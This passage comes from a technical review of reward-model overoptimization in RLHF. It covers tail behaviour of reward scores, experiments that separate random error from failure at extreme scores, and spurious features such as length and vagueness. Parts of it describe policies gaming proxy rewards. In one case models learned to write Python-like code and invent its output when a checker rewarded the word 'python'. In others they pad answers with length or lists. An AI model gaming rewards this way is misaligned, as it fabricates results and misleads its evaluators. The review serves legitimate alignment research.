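Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's responses also looked approximately normal, apart from some left skew, and their Hill estimate never settled on a stable value. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential plot showed an outlier. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, which would mean a power law with a = 5.

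That estimate is weak evidence of a heavy tail, since normal scores centred on zero also give about 0.20 with the cutoff at the top 4%. The estimate also depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. If the cutoff is 2, a score of 4 contributes 0.69 to the average, but adding 10 to every score reduces its contribution to 0.15. The paper gives more weight to the results for Llama's responses, because Llama is a more realistic starting policy than a random string generator.

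Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the experimenters also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, while Llama's responses averaged 0.33. Llama's log-probability for this sequence was −1,340, or about −10 per token. A uniform distribution over Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give each token about −10.4, so the sequence was almost certainly gibberish.

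A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 points of reward. (The paper gives 0.0257, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) A policy with the same divergence could instead write only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses. If scores were normally distributed, those responses would average almost five standard deviations above the mean. A sequence as improbable as the one the search found would have to score over 1,300 points above average to add one point of reward per nat.

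*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments created heavy tails artificially.

### What light-tailed scores leave open

These results are evidence against the overoptimization mechanism that requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed. They are weaker evidence about how the reward model's error is distributed, because nobody measured the gold reward of the same responses.

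If error is independent of gold reward, a heavy upper tail in the error produces one in the proxy reward, so a light-tailed proxy reward implies light-tailed error. This inference fails without independence. For example, a terrible response with a gold reward of −48 and a proxy reward of 2 has an error of 50, but its proxy reward looks ordinary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that proxy reward can be light-tailed when both gold reward and error are heavy-tailed, but considers this unusual. It may be less unusual for reward models if gold rewards have a long lower tail. The gold rewards that Aouad and colleagues plotted were skewed in that direction, and a reward model that gives ordinary scores to the worst responses will have its largest errors on them.

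The sample size is another limit. The highest of 16,000 scores corresponds to best-of-16,000, or about 8.7 nats of KL divergence. A kind of response that never appears in the sample could have a probability of up to about one in 5,000 (at 95% confidence), and reinforcement learning could still make it common. Llama's responses also began from five random tokens instead of a real prompt, so they are weak evidence of how scores are spread for an ordinary request. The token search reached further into the tail, but it covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a better search might find higher scores.

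### The light-tail puzzle

Light-tailed error that is independent of quality cannot make gold reward decline at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, yet Gao and colleagues observed a decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* favours the explanation that error and quality are dependent, but does not measure the dependence. It also mentions that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed error, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

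Dependence between error and quality can cause a decline even if the error is normal at every level of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error's spread varies with quality, the most extreme scores come from the level where the spread is largest. Suppose half of the responses are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1), and the standard deviation of the error is 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. A proxy reward of 2 is then 3.7 times as likely to come from a good response as from a bad one. A proxy reward of 6 requires an error of 5 standard deviations from a good response but only 3.5 from a bad one, so it is nearly 300 times as likely to come from a bad one.

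This reward model would rank 81% of good–bad pairs correctly, and its scores would be light-tailed and skewed to the left, as Starling's were. Starling's scores are therefore compatible with a severe decline, but the resemblance is not evidence that Starling has this flaw, because many harmless patterns of error would produce the same skew.

Under best-of-n, gold reward can fall temporarily even when the error is light-tailed and independent. Gui and colleagues show that it never falls if the error is independent and has a log-concave density, meaning that the density's logarithm never bends upward. The normal distribution meets this condition, but a distribution with a small separate cluster of large errors does not.

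For example, suppose gold reward is standard normal, and the reward model overrates a random one in 1,000 responses by 10 units and scores the rest exactly. This error is bounded and independent of quality. Gold reward under best-of-n peaks at about 2.3 near n = 150, falls to about 0.9 by n = 2,500 and then rises again, because larger batches contain more overrated responses to choose from. In a Q–Q plot of 16,000 scores, about 16 points would lie far above the line. Judging by the plots for Llama's responses, Starling probably has no cluster this common, but a cluster a hundred times rarer could easily be missed.

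### Accuracy among good responses

One way to find the reward model errors that matter is to test whether the model can rank the best responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in ranking these responses dominate the result of KL-penalized training. In their model, gold reward is a percentile between 0 and 1, and the proxy assigns the same set of values in a different order. The optimal policy weights responses exponentially by proxy reward, so with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, responses in the top 10% of proxy reward make up 63% of its output.

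They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward responses, but their own formula shows that the kind of inaccuracy matters. If the proxy exactly reverses the order of the best 10% of responses, average gold reward peaks at about 0.925 and then falls only to 0.90. If it reverses the best half, gold reward peaks at about 0.63 and then falls to 0.5, the starting average. Confusing excellent responses with good ones therefore lowers gold reward only slightly, and a severe decline requires the proxy to give high scores to mediocre or bad responses.

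Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy, but for rubrics instead of a trained reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against it. On 1,000 prompts, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker language model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Refining the rubrics to distinguish varied strong responses raised these figures to 69.8% and 47.9%. In long training runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and got worse quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

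Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria, so the 40.3% figure does not mean that the rubrics usually preferred the worse response. Their "high-reward" pairs consisted of ordinary responses from a stronger model, not the highest-scoring responses from a single policy.

Random error alone would also make strong responses harder to rank, because they differ less in quality. In the usual example, where quality and error are independent standard normal variables, accuracy is 75% on random pairs but only about 61% on pairs from the best 10% of responses by gold reward. Among responses selected for extremely high proxy reward, it approaches 50%. Both regressional and extremal Goodhart therefore predict low accuracy among top responses. Accuracy clearly below 50% among the responses with the highest proxy reward, or an average gold reward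 that falls as proxy reward rises, would be a sign of something worse than random error.

### Gold reward at each score percentile

Exponentiating normally distributed proxy rewards would make them heavy-tailed without changing their percentiles or the response that best-of-n returns. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem by converting proxy rewards to percentiles and estimating the average gold reward at each one.

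They use the percentile curve to calculate the n at which gold reward peaks. A small increase in n shifts probability toward roughly the top 1/n of responses and away from the rest. Gold reward therefore peaks at about n = 100 when the top 1% of responses are, on a weighted average, no better than the lower-ranked responses that best-of-100 sometimes returns instead. Khalaf and colleagues applied this method to their trained proxies on 800 prompts. In the runs where gold reward fell, the proxy's top responses were worse than those ranked somewhat lower, which extremal Goodhart predicts and independent normal error cannot explain.

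Gui and colleagues used a simpler statistic in their survey of 13 reward models. They took the average correctness of the top four responses to a prompt and subtracted the average for all 32. The difference was positive in 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model. All six negative results came from one set of programming problems. For four of those six reward models, limiting n significantly improved accuracy on data not used to choose the limit.

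Independent error cannot make the top-scoring responses worse than average, so a negative difference means that these reward models' error depends on quality for at least some prompts. One of the four was a Starling 7B model, from the same family as the one whose scores for Llama's responses looked normal. Selecting the best of 32 programs by its scores gave accuracy 16.5 percentage points lower than picking one at random. This supports the explanation of the light-tail puzzle that *Catastrophic Goodhart* favors, though it concerns the correctness of programs and not the gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

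It supports extremal Goodhart less clearly, since three of the four reward models, including Starling, lowered accuracy from the start. The 59 positive results are consistent with random error alone, but they don't prove that random error is the only cause. A positive difference means only that the top four responses beat the average, so correctness could still have peaked further down the ranking. A sample of 32 responses is also too small to measure the top 1%.

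The best evidence on the top 1% comes from 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the reward model Tulu was given the question and answer in the normal format, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, in a different format, its top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. A second reward model, Skywork, did slightly better without the question, with its top 1% correct 10.1 points more often than average instead of 8.4. The relation between a reward model's error and answer quality can therefore change with the input the model is given.

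Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements on one half of the data predict where limiting n helps on the other half. They rated each measurement on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average correctness of the top four responses, relative to all responses, scored 0.983. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, but limiting n helped in only nine of the 130 cases, which is too few to distinguish scores this close. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no correctness labels, scored 0.355.

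## Experiments that separate random error from failure at extreme scores

Scoring a fixed set of responses shows where a reward model goes wrong, but not why. Experiments can help explain the errors by changing one source of error while holding the rest fixed. Five designs could help separate random error from failure at extreme scores. Researchers have run experiments similar to most of them, usually for other purposes, but several of the versions that would separate the two most clearly have only been proposed.

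### Adding known noise to the gold reward

In this design, the experimenter adds random noise Z to the gold reward V and optimizes the sum. The noise is the only error, so any loss of gold reward is due to random error alone. The design also uses the real distribution of gold rewards, which may be skewed.

The result is most useful as a baseline for a trained reward model. The experimenter raises the noise variance until the noisy score ranks as many pairs correctly as the trained model does, then runs best-of-n with both. If both rank 75% of pairs correctly, and the gold rewards and noise are normally distributed, the noisy score gives a gold reward of 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. If the trained model gave 1.70 at n = 100 and 1.40 at n = 1,000, it would fall 0.89 short at the larger n, and normal error independent of quality could not explain the shortfall. The comparison would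 take little work, because existing datasets contain gold scores for thousands of responses per prompt, but it appears that no one has run it. Most published simulations of independent error also simulate the gold rewards.

Under reinforcement learning, the result depends on whether the noise has a pattern that the policy can learn. *ReDit* (2025), which adds Gaussian noise to rewards to speed up training, proves that the noise leaves the expected policy update unchanged, because mean-zero noise drawn afresh for each response favours no kind of response. The policy therefore cannot select for it, and even the proxy–gold gap disappears on average. Best-of-n does select for it, because it keeps the highest-scoring response and a high noise draw raises a response's score.

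A trained reward model's errors, by contrast, are fixed, and similar texts tend to get similar errors. Testing with noise redrawn at every query therefore makes random error look safer under reinforcement learning than it is. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) tests robustness both to such noise and to a fixed bump added to the reward in one region of the action space. A fair test for language models would need something in between, such as a random but smooth function of a response's internal representation.

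The closest completed study replaced the gold reward model with an exact answer checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they introduced one kind of error at a time. Flipping rewards at random, at rates of 20% or 50%, slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Theory predicts this because correct answers still earned more than wrong ones on average.

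Systematic errors did much more damage when they rewarded wrong answers. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stalled because almost all responses earned the same reward. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too low. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, whereas "Certainly" was followed by ordinary working. The rule was otherwise the same, so the damage depended on the behaviour that came with the word, and the error rate at the start of training did not predict it.

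*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, likewise finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. This finding provides little evidence about extremal Goodhart, because a reward that is either 0 or 1 has no extreme scores.

Adding noise to the preference labels is a different experiment, because the reward model may learn systematic errors from the wrong labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise lowered the gold reward for every training algorithm it tested. Aouad and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, in which 33.6% of the labels differed but the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the test responses were the same. Such experiments measure the total effect of noisy labels, whichever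 mechanism produces it.

### Predicting high n from ordinary responses

Another test is to fit the conditional mean curve m(u) to responses with ordinary scores, use the fit to predict the gold reward at high n, and then measure that gold reward. The reward model and starting policy stay fixed. If the gold reward is normal and the error is independent and normal, m(u) is a straight line that continues to high scores, so the measured gold reward should match the prediction. Under extremal Goodhart, it should fall below the prediction.

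The fit must exclude the highest scores. Average gold reward under best-of-n equals the average of m(U), so a curve fitted to the whole range would predict the result whatever the mechanism. If the fit covers only the lower 99% of scores, the prediction for n = 1,000 depends almost entirely on extrapolation, because the selected sample comes from the top 1% of scores 99.996% of the time.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar test at n = 60,000, but they extrapolated a curve of gold reward against d that already bent downward. Its success shows that the bend continued smoothly, but not that ordinary responses predict the extremes. Their extrapolations of the proxy reward were systematically too low at higher KL divergence. The proxy cannot suffer from Goodhart's law with respect to itself, so a failed extrapolation may only mean that the formula was wrong.

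Skewed gold rewards, such as those caused by a ceiling on quality, also bend m(u), which is a further confound. Tweedie's formula suggests a check for this, though it is still only a proposal. If the error is normal and independent of quality, the slope of m(u) is proportional to the variance of gold reward around the curve. Suppose the slope drops from 0.5 at ordinary scores to 0.1 near the top. If a ceiling caused the drop, the variance would also fall to a fifth of its value at ordinary scores, because nearly all the top responses would be close to the maximum. If the variance stays the same, the error is not normal, not independent of quality, or both. The check works for any distribution of gold reward and doesn't require knowing the proxy's units, but it needs many responses to each prompt.

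Even a successful prediction applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68% of one generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger generator's.

### Scoring the chosen responses with another reward model

Let U₁ be the score of the reward model that selects the responses, and U₂ the score that a separately trained reward model gives the same responses. The gap then splits in two:

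U₁ − V = (U₁ − U₂) + (U₂ − V).

The difference U₁ − U₂ measures error peculiar to the selecting model. The remainder, U₂ − V, is error that both models share.

Suppose gold reward V has variance 1 and each model's error is the sum of a shared part and a part peculiar to that model, each with variance 0.5, all normal and independent. Best-of-100 selection on U₁ gives an average U₁ of 3.55. The two scores have covariance 1.5 and U₁ has variance 2, so U₂ averages three-quarters as much, or 2.66. Gold reward averages half as much as U₁, or 1.77. The gap of 1.77 between U₁ and gold reward is half peculiar error and half shared error, about 0.89 each. U₂ would average 1.77, the same as gold reward, if all the error were peculiar. If all of it were shared, U₂ would average 3.55, the same as U₁, and comparing the two scores would not reveal any of the error.

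What counts as shared depends on how the two models differ:

| What differs between the models | Error that this moves into U₁ − U₂ |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Chance effects of training on the comparisons |
| Pretraining seed | Chance differences in how the base models represent text |
| Set of comparisons | Chance effects of which pairs were labelled, and individual labelling mistakes |
| Labellers | Preferences peculiar to one group of labellers |

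Errors that models share can include random labelling mistakes, and errors peculiar to one model can include extremal failures, so neither group corresponds to a single mechanism. Training on separate data also doesn't remove every error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model of the wrong form predicts well on average but greatly overrates the option it recommends, whose true value is zero. This happens even with randomly assigned data and separate samples for choosing and evaluating. Another model of the same form would make the same mistake.

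How the split changes with n is more informative than its size. If all scores are jointly normal, the rise in U₂ is a fixed share of the rise in U₁ (75% in the example). If that share dropped as n increased, it would mean that the models disagree more about top-scoring responses than their ordinary disagreement predicts. That would be a sign of failure at extreme scores, but only of failures that differ between models.

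### The effect of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the closest completed version of this experiment in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in a dialogue, used human preferences.

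The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on the summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds made the same choice only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared a pretraining seed.

The average scores of the chosen summaries show how much of the apparent gain was peculiar to the selecting model. These are for the largest size:

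| n | Selecting model | Same pretraining, other fine-tuning seed | Other pretraining seed | Share of gain confirmed by other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | – |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 | 76% |
| 8 | 2.157 | 2.001 | 1.806 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 76% |

At n = 64, the reward model used for selection overstated the score by 0.53 relative to models with other pretraining seeds. Relative to models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, the overstatement was 0.25, less than half as much. Using larger models did not reduce the overstatement.

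The confirmed share is nearly constant as n grows, as expected if the scores are jointly normal. Across both preference tasks and all three sizes, it was between 76% and 83% at n = 2 and at most 3.4 percentage points lower at the largest n (64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue). At these modest levels of optimization, the error that depends on the seed therefore behaves much like random error. The declines are in the direction expected under extremal Goodhart, but they are too small to account for a fall in gold reward.

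During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the shift in the policy's outputs. Part of the drop could have a simpler cause. If the outputs become more alike in quality, rank correlation falls even when the errors stay the same size.

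These numbers do not measure U₂ − V, because the stand-in for gold reward was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the same preference data, and its scores have their own zero point and scale. Its average score for dialogue policies trained against single small reward models still fell from 1.43 to 1.03 to −0.35 as the KL penalty coefficient went from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator. This suggests that the T5 evaluator misses some overoptimization because it shares errors with reward models trained on the same comparisons.

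The policies' outputs also showed errors that the reward models shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so labellers showed no clear preference for lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half the answers from policies trained on three of the five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and from the policy trained on the average of all five. Training on the averaged reward also doubled the length of summaries. Trying more seeds does not remove this kind of error from U₂ − V, which also limits how much ensembles can help.

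Eisenstein and colleagues varied seeds but not data. They describe an earlier experiment by Bai and co-workers (2022) that instead varied the data, training two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset and optimizing a policy against one of them. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two models shared their pretraining, so the gap probably understates the error peculiar to one model. A full version would vary seeds and data together, and label the data with a gold model so that U₂ − V can also be measured.

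Differences in the zero point and scale of reward models' scores can spoil the comparison. The zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Scale can also differ between models, and a more confident model will show larger gains for the same responses. Using each model in turn to select responses, then averaging the results, removes most of this scale problem.

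Some recent theory divides the error differently. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses bias, variance and covariance terms, which correspond to the identity

E[(U − V)²] = (E[U] − E[V])² + Var(U) + Var(V) − 2Cov(U, V).

The variance here is across one policy's responses, not across retrained models as in a seed comparison, so the terms cannot identify random error. With independent standard normal V and Z, the right-hand side is 0 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A reward model whose only fault is rewarding wordiness, as in the earlier length example, gives the same four numbers.

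### Relabelling what the policy writes

Experimenters can also label responses from the optimized policy, train a new reward model on them, and see how much of the gap closes. As before, a control model gets the same number of new labels on the starting policy's responses. They can measure the gap twice, once by rescoring the first optimized policy's outputs and once after optimizing a policy against the new model.

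| Measurement | Random error only | Failure on unfamiliar responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs rescored by the control model | Gap closes | Gap remains if the models extrapolate alike |
| Old outputs rescored by the model trained on them | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| New policy optimized against the model trained on old outputs | Gap returns, at about its usual size | Gap stays smaller up to the same distance |

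These predictions assume that both new models are trained only on new comparisons. If they are also trained on the old ones, they will share some of the original model's random errors, and part of the gap will remain after rescoring.

The last row is the most useful. Rescoring removes random error because the new model's mistakes did not affect which responses were chosen. Optimizing against the new model then selects for its mistakes, and the gap returns.

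If the new labels come from different prompts as well as a different policy, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two shifts. Holding the prompts fixed avoids this confound. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the effect of a shift in prompts separately, because it has a different cause and needs a different fix. A feature that the new comparisons don't contrast is harder to deal with, because the gap it causes can survive relabelling.

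Gao and colleagues derived a formula for repeated relabelling but left the experiment to future work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a variant that collects no new labels. The variant periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. It produced better policies on summarization and chat.

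That result is some evidence against random error as the whole explanation, because reweighting reduces the effective number of sampled responses. With exponential weights and normally distributed scores, the number falls by a factor of e^(2KL), which is about 7 at 1 nat and 22,000 at 5 nats. If random error were the only problem, this reduction should have made the reward model worse. The improvement suggests that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses fit later ones poorly, but it doesn't show whether extreme values or a spurious feature caused the misfit.

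### Comparing optimizers at equal proxy reward

The last design varies the optimizer but holds the reward model, the starting policy and the average proxy reward fixed. If m(u), the average gold reward at proxy score u, is linear, every method that weights responses by score alone gives the same average gold reward, because the average of a linear function depends only on the average score. If random error explains the overoptimization, best-of-n and reinforcement learning should therefore give the same average gold reward, provided the errors have no pattern that training can learn.

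Matching on KL divergence would not work, because even two reinforcement learning runs at the same divergence can have different gaps between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably changing the gold reward.

In one comparison at equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning started with a lower gold reward than best-of-n but peaked higher. Padding answers or exploiting text that best-of-n could not reach could explain the early shortfall but would not explain the higher peak.

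The learning algorithm is a confound. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, and finds that some reward errors make gold reward rise faster. For example, underrating mediocre responses can steer the policy away from them and towards better ones. Whether an error does harm depends on the starting policy and the algorithm as well as the reward model, so two optimizers can get different results from the same error.

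Comparing best-of-n, exponential weighting and a trained policy would help separate random error from failure at extreme scores. Aouad and colleagues applied the first two methods to the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so those methods can differ only in how they spread weight over the scores. Adding a trained policy at the same proxy reward for each prompt would show what training does beyond reweighting. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues ran all three methods.

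### Combining the designs

No single experiment is enough to separate random error from failure at extreme scores. Adding known noise shows what random error would do, but not what a real reward model's error is like. Extrapolating m(u) can't cover text that the starting policy never writes. A second reward model can't detect errors it shares with the first, and relabelling changes the amount of data as well as its source. Comparing optimizers can show that their results differ, but not why.

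The most informative combination would use one gold model, with proxies that differ in both seed and data. It would run best-of-n against a matched-noise baseline, then compare a trained policy with exponential weighting at equal proxy reward, and finally relabel that policy's outputs. The mechanisms predict different patterns:

| Measurement | Random error | Failure at high scores within the samples | Failure only on text outside the samples | Useless filler that the proxy rewards |
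|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n against matched noise | Same gold reward | Lower at high n | Same | About the same |
| Trained policy against exponential weighting | Same | About the same | Lower | Lower |
| Gap after relabelling and optimizing again | Returns | Shrinks | Shrinks | Persists unless labels contrast filler |

Comparing proxies trained with different seeds and data would also measure how much of each gap is specific to one model. The two right-hand columns differ only in the last row, and only if the new labels don't happen to contrast padded answers with plain ones. Telling them apart reliably requires adding filler to ordinary answers, the direct intervention described earlier.

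## Evidence on spurious features such as length

Reward models give higher scores for features that people do not value, and in some training runs nearly all of the rise in proxy reward came with longer answers. Studies of length and style rarely track gold reward as optimization continues, so it is less clear how much of the gold decline these features explain. The most direct test is to change one feature of ordinary answers, for example by adding filler, and compare the effects on proxy reward and judged quality.

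### How much of the proxy gain comes with length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the proxy rewards of the starting and trained policies within each bin. The average gain within bins estimates how much proxy reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

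| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of proxy gain at constant length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are against the starting policy, and the judges were language models set up to imitate human annotators.

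On WebGPT, 98% of the proxy gain disappears when length is held constant, but some of that 98% may still reflect better answers. If informative answers tend to be longer, this method counts the reward for their information as reward for length. In the earlier length–informativeness model, where the proxy scores only length, the gain at constant length is zero even though best-of-100 raises gold reward by 1.77.

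The length-only runs are better evidence because they changed the reward itself. The reward rose as an answer's length approached a target between 120 and 250 tokens, and the resulting policy did about as well with the judges as one trained on the learned reward model. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

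Strict causal Goodhart predicts the reverse, that picking long answers helps but making answers longer does not. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. Rewarding a spurious feature can therefore improve answers for a while, if the easiest way to produce the feature also adds content.

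### Estimating a feature's effect by rewriting twice

Length and reward can be correlated even if length itself doesn't affect the reward. In the length–informativeness model, a perfect reward model scores only informativeness, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with length. Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 for their WebGPT reward model. That figure alone is compatible with a reward model that doesn't use length, although their other results make this unlikely.

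The obvious alternative is to have a language model rewrite each response to change one feature, then compare the rewards. But rewriting also changes other things, such as correcting typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose cancelling these side effects by rewriting twice:

1. Take a response that has the feature, and ask a language model to remove the feature and change nothing else.
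2. Ask the model to put the feature back into that rewrite.
3. Subtract the reward of the first rewrite from the reward of the second.
4. For responses that start without the feature, add it and then remove it, and subtract the other way round. Average over all responses.

The rewriter produces both texts in each comparison, so it corrects typos in both. One of the paper's examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. The original scores −7.6, a rewrite that begins with a consonant scores −5.6, and a second rewrite that begins with a vowel again also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that beginning with a vowel has no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowers the score by two points.

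Reber and colleagues took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. As the share grew, the simpler estimates moved away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it, as it should. The double-rewrite estimate of length's effect on a sentiment classifier was also close to zero, even in data where long reviews were mostly positive.

They prove that the estimate is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects have the same distribution whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those effects contribute to the reward separately from the feature. The first assumption may not always hold. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature but 7.97 when they removed one. If removals also have larger side effects, the side effects will not fully cancel.

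For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it appeared to in the simple comparison, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

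A small average effect can still matter under optimization, because a weak KL penalty lets small differences in proxy reward change the policy a lot. RATE also measures only the proxy reward, so it can't show whether a feature that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward.

### Comparing the reward with human judgment

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human judgments with reward model scores in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same preference data scored the pairs.

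They report two measures that are easy to confuse. The miscalibration rate is how often a model disagrees with the human majority about a pair. The skew is how often it favours the answer with more of the feature, which can be compared with how often people do. Random error alone can produce a high miscalibration rate. If people and a model each favoured the vaguer answer half the time, independently, they would disagree on 50% of pairs even though neither was biased towards vagueness.

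| Feature | Reward models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness, jargon | Disagreed on more than 50% of pairs and favoured the feature much more often |
| Lists | Disagreed on only about 15% of pairs |
| Agreement with the user | Disagreed substantially, but favoured the feature about equally often |

Random error is therefore a poor explanation of the results for vagueness and jargon. Across all five features, having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a reward model's preference. Causal Goodhart requires this pattern, in which changing the feature raises the proxy reward without making people like the answer more. For lists, the reward models mostly agreed with people, so the models' preference was not clearly an error.

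When training pairs were added in which the rejected answer had more of the feature, the average difference in skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the miscalibration rate fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Much of the disagreement evidently did not come from a general preference for these features. The answers were ordinary ones from GPT-4o, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much harm the same preferences do after heavy optimization.

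### Remedies that target a feature

If a reward model relies on length only because its training data favours long answers, balancing the data should reduce that reliance. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that beat those of ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

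*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs whose sum is trained to predict the preferences. Extra terms in the training loss push one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers discard the length output and train the policy on the other. This nearly eliminated the reward's overall correlation with length, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The *ODIN* reward model still favoured long answers. It was right on 82.4% of test pairs when the better answer was longer and on 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. Since the better answer was longer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that *ODIN* chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, and the ordinary model about 78%. A preference for longer answers to the same prompt may have survived because the training loss computes the correlation over batches that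 mix prompts.

Policies trained with this reward model were nevertheless better. GPT-4 rated them higher than ordinary policies of the same average length when answers averaged at least 210 tokens. Eight student raters also preferred them at three matched lengths, most clearly at the longest. Rewarding length had apparently come at the expense of rewarding content. The study did not use a gold reward model, and comparisons at equal length don't show whether quality would have fallen later in training.

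Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid having to name the spurious features. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify what makes an answer to a given question good, then to improve or degrade answers in one of those respects at a time. The reward model learns to rank the resulting pairs. It also learns to treat pairs of answers as ties when they are attached to an unrelated question, since neither answer is useful there and they differ only in irrelevant ways. Every version trained with some kind of tie was more robust to changes in wording and format than the version trained without ties.

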